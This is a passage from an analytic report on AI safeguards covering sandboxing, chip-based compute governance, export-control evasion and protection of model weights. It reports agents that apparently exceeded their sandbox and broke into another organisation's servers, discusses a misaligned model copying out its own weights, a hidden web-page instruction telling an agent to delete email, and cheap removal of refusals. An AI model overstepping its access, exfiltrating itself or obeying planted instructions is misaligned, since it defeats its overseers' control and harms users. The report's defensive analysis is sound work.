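Complete isolation would be awkward even during research. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that physically disconnecting the data centres would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world, and he doubted the extra security would justify the expense. According to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI says some of its monitoring and testing still needs outside connections.

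The problem is harder when testing for dangerous abilities. If AISI cuts off internet access, its results may understate what a criminal with internet access could do with the same model, but if it allows access, the test itself may hurt someone. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of this trade-off, and TechCentral.ie reports that the company has since disabled live web access in its internal evaluations.

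A developer can reduce this trade-off by setting access separately for each job. Suppose that of 100 jobs, 70 need only the files in the sandbox, 20 need to read web pages, and 10 need to change something on a live system. A single sandbox loose enough for all of them would let the other 90 change live systems too, though they don't need to. With separate settings, only the 10 would have that access, and the developer could watch them closely or have a person approve each change. AISI is doing something similar by building finer network controls into its hacking exercises, so that an agent can reach the tools it needs but not everybody else's systems.

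OpenAI plans to keep its frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget points out that OpenAI hasn't said what those safeguards would be. Without a stated standard, OpenAI could broaden access because of pressure to make the agents more useful.

### What can a sandbox do about a customer?

When a customer uses an agent on the developer's servers, limits on tools and permissions can stop him from using it to do harm. If he tells it to attack a company's website and its sandbox doesn't allow connections to that website, the attack fails even if the model tries to carry it out. The limits also stop him from using the agent to read other customers' files. They also protect the customer himself. If a web page contains hidden instructions that tell his agent to delete his email, the agent can't do so if it only has permission to read email.

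But a sandbox has to let the answer reach the customer, who is paying for it. The man trying to grow a dangerous bacterium wants a paragraph explaining why one step keeps failing. The model can write that paragraph without files, tools or a network connection, and the harm happens later, in his laboratory. In terms of the three conditions, he doesn't have to pass through the sandbox to do the harm.

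Sandboxing only partly stops cyber misuse. A customer can copy the attack code out of the conversation and run it on his own computer. He loses the agent's speed and its ability to react when something goes wrong, which matters in a long break-in but hardly at all if one short program is enough. Some coding agents also run on the customer's own machine, where he may control the permissions and be able to loosen them.

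### The developer who owns the sandbox, and the thief outside it

A sandbox isolates a model from the outside world, but the developer controls its settings. AISI opened its network by choosing a setting. It had sound scientific reasons, but a rogue developer could do the same for bad ones. A rogue developer could also keep the sandbox closed to prevent accidents and still use the model for whatever it liked. Sandboxing therefore fails both the second and third conditions against a rogue developer.

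Good sandboxing might even help a rogue developer hide. Hugging Face announced the July break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible. Outsiders knew something was wrong because the agents had left traces on another organization's servers. A model in a perfectly sealed cluster would leave no such traces outside it, so a regulator would find it harder to discover a secret training run there.

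A weight thief runs the model outside the developer's sandbox. He may well build his own, since a misaligned model could damage his systems too. But he would build it to protect himself, and he has no reason to block the model's connections to his targets.

If a model copied its own weights to an outside computer, the developer's sandbox would not contain the copy, and repairing the sandbox afterwards would not change that. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to copy its weights in its three incidents.

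## Whom does hardware-enabled compute governance stop?

The developer runs every control described so far, so none of them stops a developer who wants to get around it. But most developers have to buy or rent their chips from somebody else. If a government requires a control to be built into the chip, or attaches one to its sale, the developer gets the control along with the chip.

### Why can anyone govern compute?

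Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons compute is easier to regulate than data, algorithms or finished models.

Compute is detectable because a large training run needs a building full of machines and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable because a seller can refuse to supply a chip, whereas anyone who has an algorithm or a file of weights can copy it. It is also countable in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as one multiplication, and the number of FLOP in a training run roughly indicates how capable the model will be.

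Advanced AI chips also come from very few companies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites Nvidia in design, the Taiwanese firm TSMC in manufacturing and the Dutch firm ASML in chipmaking machines. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 were advanced AI chips, so a rule can cover them without affecting phones and laptops.

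The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP until a new administration revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on developers' own figures. As Ansari points out, no government has yet set up an independent technical way to check those figures, and a rogue developer would report a lower number.

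### What could a chip report or refuse?

Ansari lists 20 mechanisms and grades each as deployable now, near-term, in need of research, or speculative. The grades are based on one author's reading of published work, so secret projects may be further along. Six of the mechanisms matter most here.

| Mechanism | What it does | Ansari's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Workload classification | Tells AI training from other computing | Deployable now if the data centre cooperates, near-term if it may cheat |
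| Location verification | Shows roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software, needs research for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Attestation | Proves what hardware and software are running | Near-term using today's commercial features, needs research to withstand a government |
| On-chip metering | Counts the operations a chip performs | Needs research |
| Expiring licences | Slow or stop a chip unless somebody renews its licence | Needs research, and remote shutdown is politically speculative |
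| Guarantee processor | Checks a chip's work against a set of rules | Needs research |

Workload classification tries to recognise training runs from outward signs. A large training run keeps thousands of chips close to full load for weeks and makes them exchange data in a regular pattern, which most other computing does not. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model when nobody was trying to fool it. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. If 100 jobs in 10,000 are training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of training runs and 5% of other jobs, it will flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs. A developer could also add pointless calculations to disguise the pattern, and researchers have not systematically tested how well the software copes with that.

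O'Gara and colleagues explain how a server in a known place can verify a chip's location. The server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key that no other chip has. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes at most 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China.

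A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because a busy network also causes delays. But adding delay can't make a chip look closer than it is, so a smuggler would probably have to extract its key. The method is also cheap. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

Attestation relies on a key that the chipmaker burns into each chip at the factory. When the chip starts up, it checks that its basic software carries the maker's signature. It can then sign a statement of what it is running. Nvidia's H100 chip already does this, mainly to protect companies that share a cloud provider's machines. In principle, a developer could use the same feature to prove to a regulator that it had run a particular safety test, without handing over the model. But Ansari reports that the current version can't cover a job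 spread over several chips, and a frontier run uses thousands. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into the protected areas of Intel's processors, which work similarly.

The H100 also has counters for its operations, but they are meant for debugging, and anyone who can change the chip's basic software may be able to change the count. A regulator would need a meter that the chip's owner couldn't alter, and the chip would have to sign the total. O'Gara and colleagues propose that the owner share the chip's public key before counting starts, so that the regulator can later detect forged reports. Nobody has published a working prototype of such a meter.

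Licences limit how much work a metered chip can do. A regulator signs a licence for a set number of operations, and the chip deducts each one it performs. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down (to 1% of its normal speed in one scheme) or stops until its owner loads another licence. Intel has already sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so part of the idea has been on the market for some time.

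Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which thousands of tiny blocks across the chip each check the licence separately, so disabling one gains an attacker little. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari suspects the blocks would need to be bigger, because ones that small have little room for defences against an attacker who measures their power use or disturbs their voltage.

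A guarantee processor is a second processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. Since all instructions and data pass through it, it can count operations, record which data the developer used for training, and refuse work that breaks a rule. If somebody opens its sealed enclosure, the processor wipes its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. One sealed box is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but an attacker who gets into it defeats the whole control. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, although they expect early ones to compromise on security.

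### How strong does the lock have to be?

Any of these mechanisms would sit in the adversary's own building, so Ansari divides potential attackers into three tiers.

Companies that want to avoid paying for licences or filing reports would mostly attack the software, and existing techniques can in principle stop them. Well-funded criminal groups could also use commercially available equipment to read a chip's secrets from its power consumption. Governments can cut a chip open and rewire it, but they would have to do this chip by chip, and rewiring thousands would be too expensive even for them. Their better option is to plant a weakness at the factory, which would affect every chip on the production line.

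Ansari concludes that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof. For the first two tiers it only has to make cheating more expensive than obeying, and for governments it has to leave evidence of tampering that an inspector can find. The International Atomic Energy Agency works to a similar standard when it checks that countries haven't diverted nuclear material.

This argument depends on the attacker needing thousands of chips. Someone who needs only eight can afford to open eight.

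### What can a compute rule see?

Suppose a rogue developer secretly trains a new frontier model. Assume that the run takes 10²⁶ FLOP and that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed. In 90 days, one chip does

4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP,

so the run needs about 32,000 chips.

Now suppose the developer already has a model and retrains it, perhaps to remove its refusals or make it better at hacking. If this takes 10²¹ FLOP, eight chips will finish it in

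10²¹ ÷ (8 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 312,500 seconds, or 3.6 days.

The last line of the table assumes that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment.

| | Training a new model | Retraining an existing one |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 10²⁶ | 10²¹ |
| Chips | 32,000 | 8 |
| Time | 90 days | 3.6 days |
| Power | 45 megawatts | 11 kilowatts |

The training run uses as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes. The retraining fits on a single server and uses about as much as a home charger for an electric car. On the big cluster, the retraining would take the developer 78 seconds.

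A compute rule can therefore catch someone who trains a frontier model from scratch, but not someone who retrains an existing one. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this. A single chip performs 10²¹ FLOP in 29 days, so a threshold low enough to catch retraining would also catch almost everyone who uses these chips for a month.

Even the large run may be hard to recognise. Suppose the developer has 100,000 registered chips and claims they are all serving customers, while 32,000 are doing the secret training. A meter would show busy chips either way, so inspectors need to know what the chips were working on. Ansari describes a proposal by Shavit in which each chip regularly records a digital fingerprint of the weights it is training, and inspectors examine the records of a random sample of chips. If they sample ten chips, the chance of picking at least one from the secret run is 1 − 0.68¹⁰,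 or about 98%. If the developer is instead retraining a model on only eight chips, the chance is less than 0.1%.

The developer could also divide a run among several cloud companies so that each part stays below the reporting threshold, just as criminals split cash deposits to avoid a bank's reports. Ansari cites a calculation that the developers of BLOOM, an earlier language model, could have disguised its 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP of training as 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP. Somebody has to add up the jobs across companies to catch this.

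Still, against a rogue developer, hardware controls meet the three conditions better than any control the developer runs itself. The developer can't train a frontier model without chips, it would find a sealed meter hard to alter at scale, and the regulator who reads the meter wants it to work. But sealed meters don't exist yet, so for now a regulator would have to use cloud companies' billing records, electricity data and visits by inspectors, all of which Ansari rates as deployable. Billing records don't cover a developer's own data centres, electricity data doesn't show whether a site is training AI or running a climate simulation, and inspectors can visit only the sites they know about.

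### Smuggled and rented chips

So far, governments have controlled chips mostly at the point of sale. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the results are the best available evidence of how well a chip rule works against developers who want to evade it.

*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains why chip export rules are hard to enforce. Exporters check buyers against a list of banned organisations, but a smuggler can set up a new company within days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators may need years to expose it. In one reported case, a smuggler used a shell company in Malaysia to order 2,400 chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. The office of Senator Mike Rounds says reports have identified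 at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*).

The best-known disputed case is Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US rules bar from sale to China. He said the company had used them in Thailand, probably for training. Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026) notes that he did not publish his evidence. The technology news site The Information gave a somewhat different account, relayed in Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. It reported that Moonshot trained the model on advanced Nvidia chips from at least two Chinese cloud companies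 because no single company had enough.

Both accounts could be true, but they call for different controls. A location check should detect chips smuggled into China, but it would not detect a Chinese company renting chips in Thailand, because those chips are where their owner says they are. Detecting the rental requires checking who the customer is.

The export rules seem to make advanced chips scarcer and more expensive in China. Bloomberg found contracts from August in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. The contracts valued each server at about four and a half times the US price, according to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*. Liang Wenfeng, who runs Moonshot's rival DeepSeek, reportedly told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but Huawei could supply only 16,000. Transformer's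 *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* takes this as evidence that the rules work.

### Tracking chips after the sale

Congress is close to requiring location checks. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track the location of advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspect that banned users have obtained them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December 2026 the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. The defence bill still has to pass, but Congress has approved one every year for half a century.

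The same package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Match Act, which would press US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The Trump administration had given technical advice on the measures by November but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

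In mid-November, the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at rented chips. It requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to any data centre that serves customers in countries barred from buying them, according to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*.

Nvidia introduced location software called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. On 30 November 2026 it said it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, without waiting for the law to require it (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Neoclouds are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The software estimates a chip's location from data about its server and from communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

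This is a fairly weak version of location verification. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that the software runs on the customer's own servers and is not a tracker or off switch built into the chip. A customer who planned to smuggle the chips could presumably remove it. That would matter less if Nvidia sent an inspector whenever the software stopped reporting. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia plans physical inspections after delivery but has not said what the penalties would be. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, about as many as three of the training runs in the example would need.

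Chip controls also depend on a government willing to use them. In December 2025 the US administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. The approved chips could have been bought without smuggling, and would be enough for 27 frontier runs at once if each were as fast as the chip in the example.

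### Will compute rules go out of date?

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year (an invented rate), the training run in the example would need 4,000 chips after three years instead of 32,000. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute longer before it answers, and a limit on training doesn't cover that extra computing. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but Ansari cites a warning that a threshold low enough to stop small dangerous models would disrupt a lot of harmless research and business.

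In reply, O'Gara and colleagues argue that the rules should concentrate on the frontier, where only a handful of developers operate, each spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more. New dangerous abilities are likely to appear there first, so a compute rule could give governments some warning before the same abilities become cheap. That warning is a good reason to have the rule, but the rule offers little protection against a rogue developer who is willing to wait for costs to fall.

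Developers are also learning to train a model across distant sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) across continents, at ordinary internet speeds. In one project, the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Kimi K3 has 280 times as many parameters, and it is still unclear whether the method can scale to frontier models. If it can, a developer could put 320 chips at each of 100 sites, and no single site would look like a frontier training run.

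Distributed training most weakens proposals that limit how many chips can work together. O'Gara and colleagues describe one in which chips exchange data quickly only within an approved group, and they concede that a few hacked chips could secretly pass results between groups. Licences and location checks should be less affected because they apply to each chip. Spreading out the run doesn't reduce the number of operations, so the meter readings from all 32,000 chips would still add up to 10²⁶ FLOP.

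New on-chip controls won't be on chips already sold. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the controls, which would then take another 4 years to become sufficiently widespread. If work had begun in April 2026, when Ansari's paper came out, the controls would reach wide use sometime between late 2031 and early 2034. Governments can insist on them only while a few companies make all the advanced chips, and Ansari thinks this leverage could erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one.

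The delay is a serious problem for meters and licences, but less so for location checks, which can run as software on many existing chips. Old chips also matter less each year as they fail or fall behind newer ones, but until then a rogue developer could stockpile them.

### Who would hold the off switch?

In August 2025 Nvidia said its chips should have no kill switches or backdoors, because hackers could use them too. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". Nvidia has a commercial interest in unrestricted chips, but its worry has a precedent. The US National Security Agency's Clipper chip, which was supposed to make communications more secure, contained a backdoor that let officials read private data.

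CNAS replies that a well-designed mechanism needn't be secret or give anyone access to the user's data. A location check, for example, shows how far away the chip is but not what it is doing. The mechanism's designers could also publish how it works so that outsiders could look for flaws. This reply is persuasive for location checks but weaker for licences, because someone who stole the signing keys could license smuggled chips, and someone who disabled the licensing office could eventually stop honest users' chips.

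Countries that import chips also object that an expiring licence would let a foreign government shut down their data centres by declining to renew it. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects reactors with each country's consent and has no power to switch them off. One proposal would require several governments to approve each licence, so that no single government controlled renewal. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out the details, including what would happen if one of the governments failed to respond.

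A country that distrusts foreign chips may also try harder to make its own. Transformer accepts that export controls speed up Chinese chipmaking but thinks the time gained is worth it, since Liang expects the shortage to last at least three more years. Hardware checks might reduce the pressure on countries to make their own chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the United States would have less reason to extend its export controls to more countries if it could verify where its chips were.

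### Could a chip stop anybody else?

Hardware controls do not directly stop a misusing customer. A chip performs much the same calculations whether the customer is asking about vaccines or weapons, so no meter or location check can distinguish the two. At most, attestation might one day prove that the developer's filters were running when the request came in.

Chip controls have the same limit against distillation. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. If so, Anthropic generated those outputs on chips it was entitled to use, and no chip control could have distinguished its side of the exchange from ordinary business.

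A stop built into the chip has one advantage over OpenAI's Control Room, because a misaligned model that took over the data centre's software still couldn't switch the chips back on without a valid licence. But somebody has to notice the problem and order the stop in time, and OpenAI was slow to do so in July.

A chip with an expiring licence stops unless somebody renews the licence, so the regulator doesn't have to order a shutdown. But with 30-day licences, the chip would run for another 15 days on average after the regulator decided not to renew, which may be far too late. Hourly licences would be fast enough for some emergencies, but a cluster of 32,000 chips would need 768,000 of them a day, and a fault at the licensing office could shut down every honest user within an hour. Even hourly licences would not stop a copy of the model running on older chips elsewhere.

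A weight thief doesn't need to carry out the 10²⁶ FLOP training run, which is what compute rules are best at detecting. Eight chips with ordinary month-long licences could retrain the stolen model about eight times before the licences expired. He could also use older chips with no licence check, or tamper with eight new ones. Chips that keep the weights encrypted might make the theft harder, but once he has a usable copy, hardware controls probably won't prevent him from changing it.

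Compute controls may limit how widely a thief can use a stolen model. Asianet Newsable reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3. A thief with a model of that size could probably rent 64 chips under a false name. To attack many companies at once with 1,000 installations, he would need 64,000 chips, twice as many as the frontier training run. A cloud company might well ask what the chips were for, and a regulator could refuse to license them.

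## What keeps weights from being stolen, and what still works afterwards?

Protecting a model's weights is ordinary computer security, so it belongs to none of the four families of controls. But three of the families depend on it, because a thief can undo the alignment training and run the model without the monitors or the sandbox. So the developer has to make the weights hard to steal and, if possible, make a stolen copy less useful.

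### Five levels of security

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) sorts attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and defines a security level for each. It drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Logins that need more than a password, and a record of who had access |
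| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, and tracking of every copy |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, and two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Leading intelligence agencies in their routine operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, and four layers |
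| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, and eight layers |

Level 5 attackers are far stronger than the criminals at level 3. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares a level 5 operation to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, using methods years ahead of what the public knows.

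RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights or get closer to them, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and sending in soldiers. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. Strong protection against one method does not make up for weak protection against another.

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the top two. Some thought the measures at level 3 would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are therefore a rough guide, and the top two are the least reliable.

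### Fewer copies and fewer people

Every extra copy of the weights gives a thief another target. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of losing at least one is then about 39% with 50 copies and about 5% with five. RAND recommends keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. The developer also needs to know where the copies are before it can protect them in other ways.

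The same reasoning applies to people. Some of RAND's experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, but others considered such a large cut unnecessary or impractical. A developer can avoid part of this dispute because most researchers need to use the model but don't need the file itself. If they work through an interface that runs the model and returns the results, they can experiment without being able to copy the weights.

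The developer can require people who still have access to get a second person's approval. Anthropic included such a rule in the security measures it introduced in May 2025. Thiergart and colleagues would require two people for critical operations on the most sensitive models, and would not let anyone be alone in the rooms where those models run.

If one in 200 authorised employees would help a thief, the chance that two picked at random both would is one in 40,000. A two-person approval rule gives less protection than that, because a dishonest employee can look for a willing partner or ask a busy colleague who approves everything. But the rule also helps against outsiders, since a hacker who takes over one employee's account still needs someone else's approval.

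A misaligned model that has stolen an employee's password also needs a second approval. The developer should make sure this approval comes from a person, not from another copy of the model.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

The weights of a large model take up far more space than almost any answer it writes. A developer can use this difference by limiting how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights. If a model has a trillion parameters and stores each as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, its size is

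10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits.

Dividing by the speed of the connection gives the time a thief needs to copy it.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days |
| 0.1 megabits a second | 5 years |

Thiergart and colleagues want the hardware to enforce the limit, so that an attacker who controls all the software still can't raise it. They describe the limit as the last barrier, which should hold even if nobody notices the theft.

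Whether a limit on outgoing data prevents theft depends on the speed it allows. At 10 megabits a second, the limit mainly gives the developer time to notice. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were back on the internet for 11 days before the company investigated, long enough for a thief to copy about 60% of the weights at that speed. Spies may have much longer. RAND says most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them.

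A slower transfer limit can protect the weights even if nobody notices the theft, because the model loses much of its value while it is being copied. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best models with public weights are only several months behind the best private ones. At 1 megabit a second, a thief might spend half a year copying a model that is by then little better than those he could download for free.

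A thief can steal weights faster by compressing them. According to Forkast, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but its download is about 1.56 terabytes, or roughly 4.5 bits per parameter. At 10 megabits a second, the download would take about 14 days, compared with 52 days at 16 bits per parameter. A developer that sets its bandwidth limit based on the size of its uncompressed files could overestimate the delay several times over.

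### Is there room for honest traffic?

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful for preventing theft and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. Which view is right probably depends partly on how many people use the model.

A service that sends each of a million customers 50 tokens (word fragments) a second, at four bytes per token, sends out 200 megabytes a second in total. If a thief could hide the weights in 1% of that traffic, he would have all 2 terabytes in under 12 days. If only 1,000 researchers used the model at the same rate, he would need about 32 years.

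The limit therefore works much better for a model the developer keeps for its own research than for one it sells to the public. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research. They acknowledge that if the outputs are not much smaller than the model, the developer will need other controls.

One of their suggestions for saving bandwidth is to remove the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the protected machines. This could hamper monitors that read the reasoning, unless those monitors also run on the protected machines.

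Large transfers would have to go by encrypted drive, so the developer would again depend on the people who carry the drives. According to the draft, training a model across several sites might also become infeasible. A developer racing its competitors may be reluctant to accept these limits before any theft has occurred.

### When the model is the thief

A limit on outgoing data works the same way whether a spy or the model itself is sending the weights. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider. Their first draft has no measures specifically for such a model, but they expect many of the defences against states to help.

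The limit also makes monitoring more useful. With OpenAI's response targets, a misbehaving model might run for about an hour before somebody stops it. In that hour, a 2-terabyte model could send out 22.5% of its weights at 1 gigabit a second, but only 0.2% at 10 megabits a second. At the slower rate, it would have to avoid detection for days to send them all, although the developer would still have to close the route to stop it from resuming later.

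### Weights that only the chip can read

Encryption protects a file on a disk or in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. An attacker who controls the server might copy them at that point. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by decrypting the weights only inside hardware that has proved what it is running:

1. The developer stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key elsewhere.
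2. The chip sends an attestation of its hardware and software.
3. If the statement matches an approved setup, the developer releases the key to that chip.
4. The chip decrypts the weights in memory that the rest of the server can't read, and encrypts any sensitive data again before it leaves.

If the weights were encrypted, somebody who copied the disk, or a dishonest technician in a rented data centre, couldn't use the file without the key. Encryption is the only measure here that could still protect the weights after a theft.

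RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, rather than doing so themselves. Makers of commercial chips also don't claim that their chips can withstand physical attacks. And even if a chip runs only approved operations, an attacker might combine several that are harmless on their own to leak the weights.

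New hardware takes years to develop, so the draft urges AI companies to talk to chipmakers now. Even perfect hardware would not restrain a rogue developer, who holds the key and decides which software to approve.

### Which thieves do developers say they can stop?

In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, including a "preliminary" limit on outgoing data. The controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. This scope came from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public commitment on catastrophic risks. In the version then in force, Anthropic promised a high degree of protection against most attempts by criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The policy excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state.

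That scope is close to RAND's level 3, though it covers insiders more narrowly. It includes most of the people who might try to steal a model, but not the states with the most money and skill. Anthropic deserves credit for stating the limit, because if a company only calls its security "strong", nobody can tell which thieves it expects to stop.

Outsiders still have to take such claims largely on trust. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) listed safeguards for a typical AI company, including limits on outgoing data and access that requires several people. They based the list on public documents and reasonable assumptions. They argue that a company should disclose more about a safeguard when an analysis depends on it and outsiders can't check it.

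Level 5 is still a plan. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could achieve it yet, and that no developer could protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable states. The group behind the draft standard, which includes security staff from AI companies, wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a policy proposal, calls for a US national programme to develop the necessary hardware, software, buildings and staff vetting. A national programme seems reasonable, because few companies could defend against foreign intelligence agencies alone.

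By 2024, RAND knew of one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The public record is a poor guide to theft by states, however, because a spy agency with a stolen model would have good reason to keep quiet. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

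A thief may also want the developer's methods. In a later report, RAND points out that a developer can gather its weights in one place and guard them, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A thief who stole only the know-how would still have to train a model, which takes a lot of chips.

### What can a thief do with the weights?

The closest evidence comes from open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the published weights can do to them what a thief could do to stolen ones. A thief might have more trouble running his copy because he has no instructions, but RAND thinks he could perhaps work out the model's design from the weights.

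Removing a model's refusals is cheap. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes how researchers from Brown University and several other institutions evaluated Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, in April 2026. They retrained it with less than $500 of computing power and about ten hours of work. A newsletter article, *Kimi K2.5*, reports that its refusals fell from 100% to 5% while it kept its main abilities. By comparison, RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million for training the older GPT-4.

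Hossain and colleagues tested this more systematically by trying nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models and searching for the settings that did the most damage. They counted only attempts that lowered the model's score on a general exam by 10% or less, because a model that agrees to everything but has lost its abilities is not much use to a criminal. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more specific and convincing help. For every model, at least one kind of tampering raised the score above 0.74.

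Five of the 21 models had been specially trained to resist such tampering, but the training didn't protect them. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that inventors of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps (adjustments to the weights), while the most that other researchers had confirmed was several hundred. The 21 models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, but the Kimi result suggests that size alone offers little protection.

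Many people don't need to do the retraining themselves, because others have already shared models with the refusals removed. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 such models on Hugging Face under the term "abliterated". Someone who stole a private model would have to remove its refusals himself, but at these prices that would hardly delay him.

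### Can the developer leave the dangerous knowledge out?

Refusals are so easy to remove because the information the model was trained to withhold is still in its weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites the argument that safety training often adds a "wrapper" around a model's abilities without removing them. Keeping dangerous material out of training altogether might be a more durable approach.

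O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They searched the training text for terms associated with biological threats, which flagged about 8% of the documents. In one version they removed all the flagged documents, and in another they used a small classifier to put harmless ones back for the final stage of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining text. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

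The filtered models resisted relearning the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Retraining on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid another defence.

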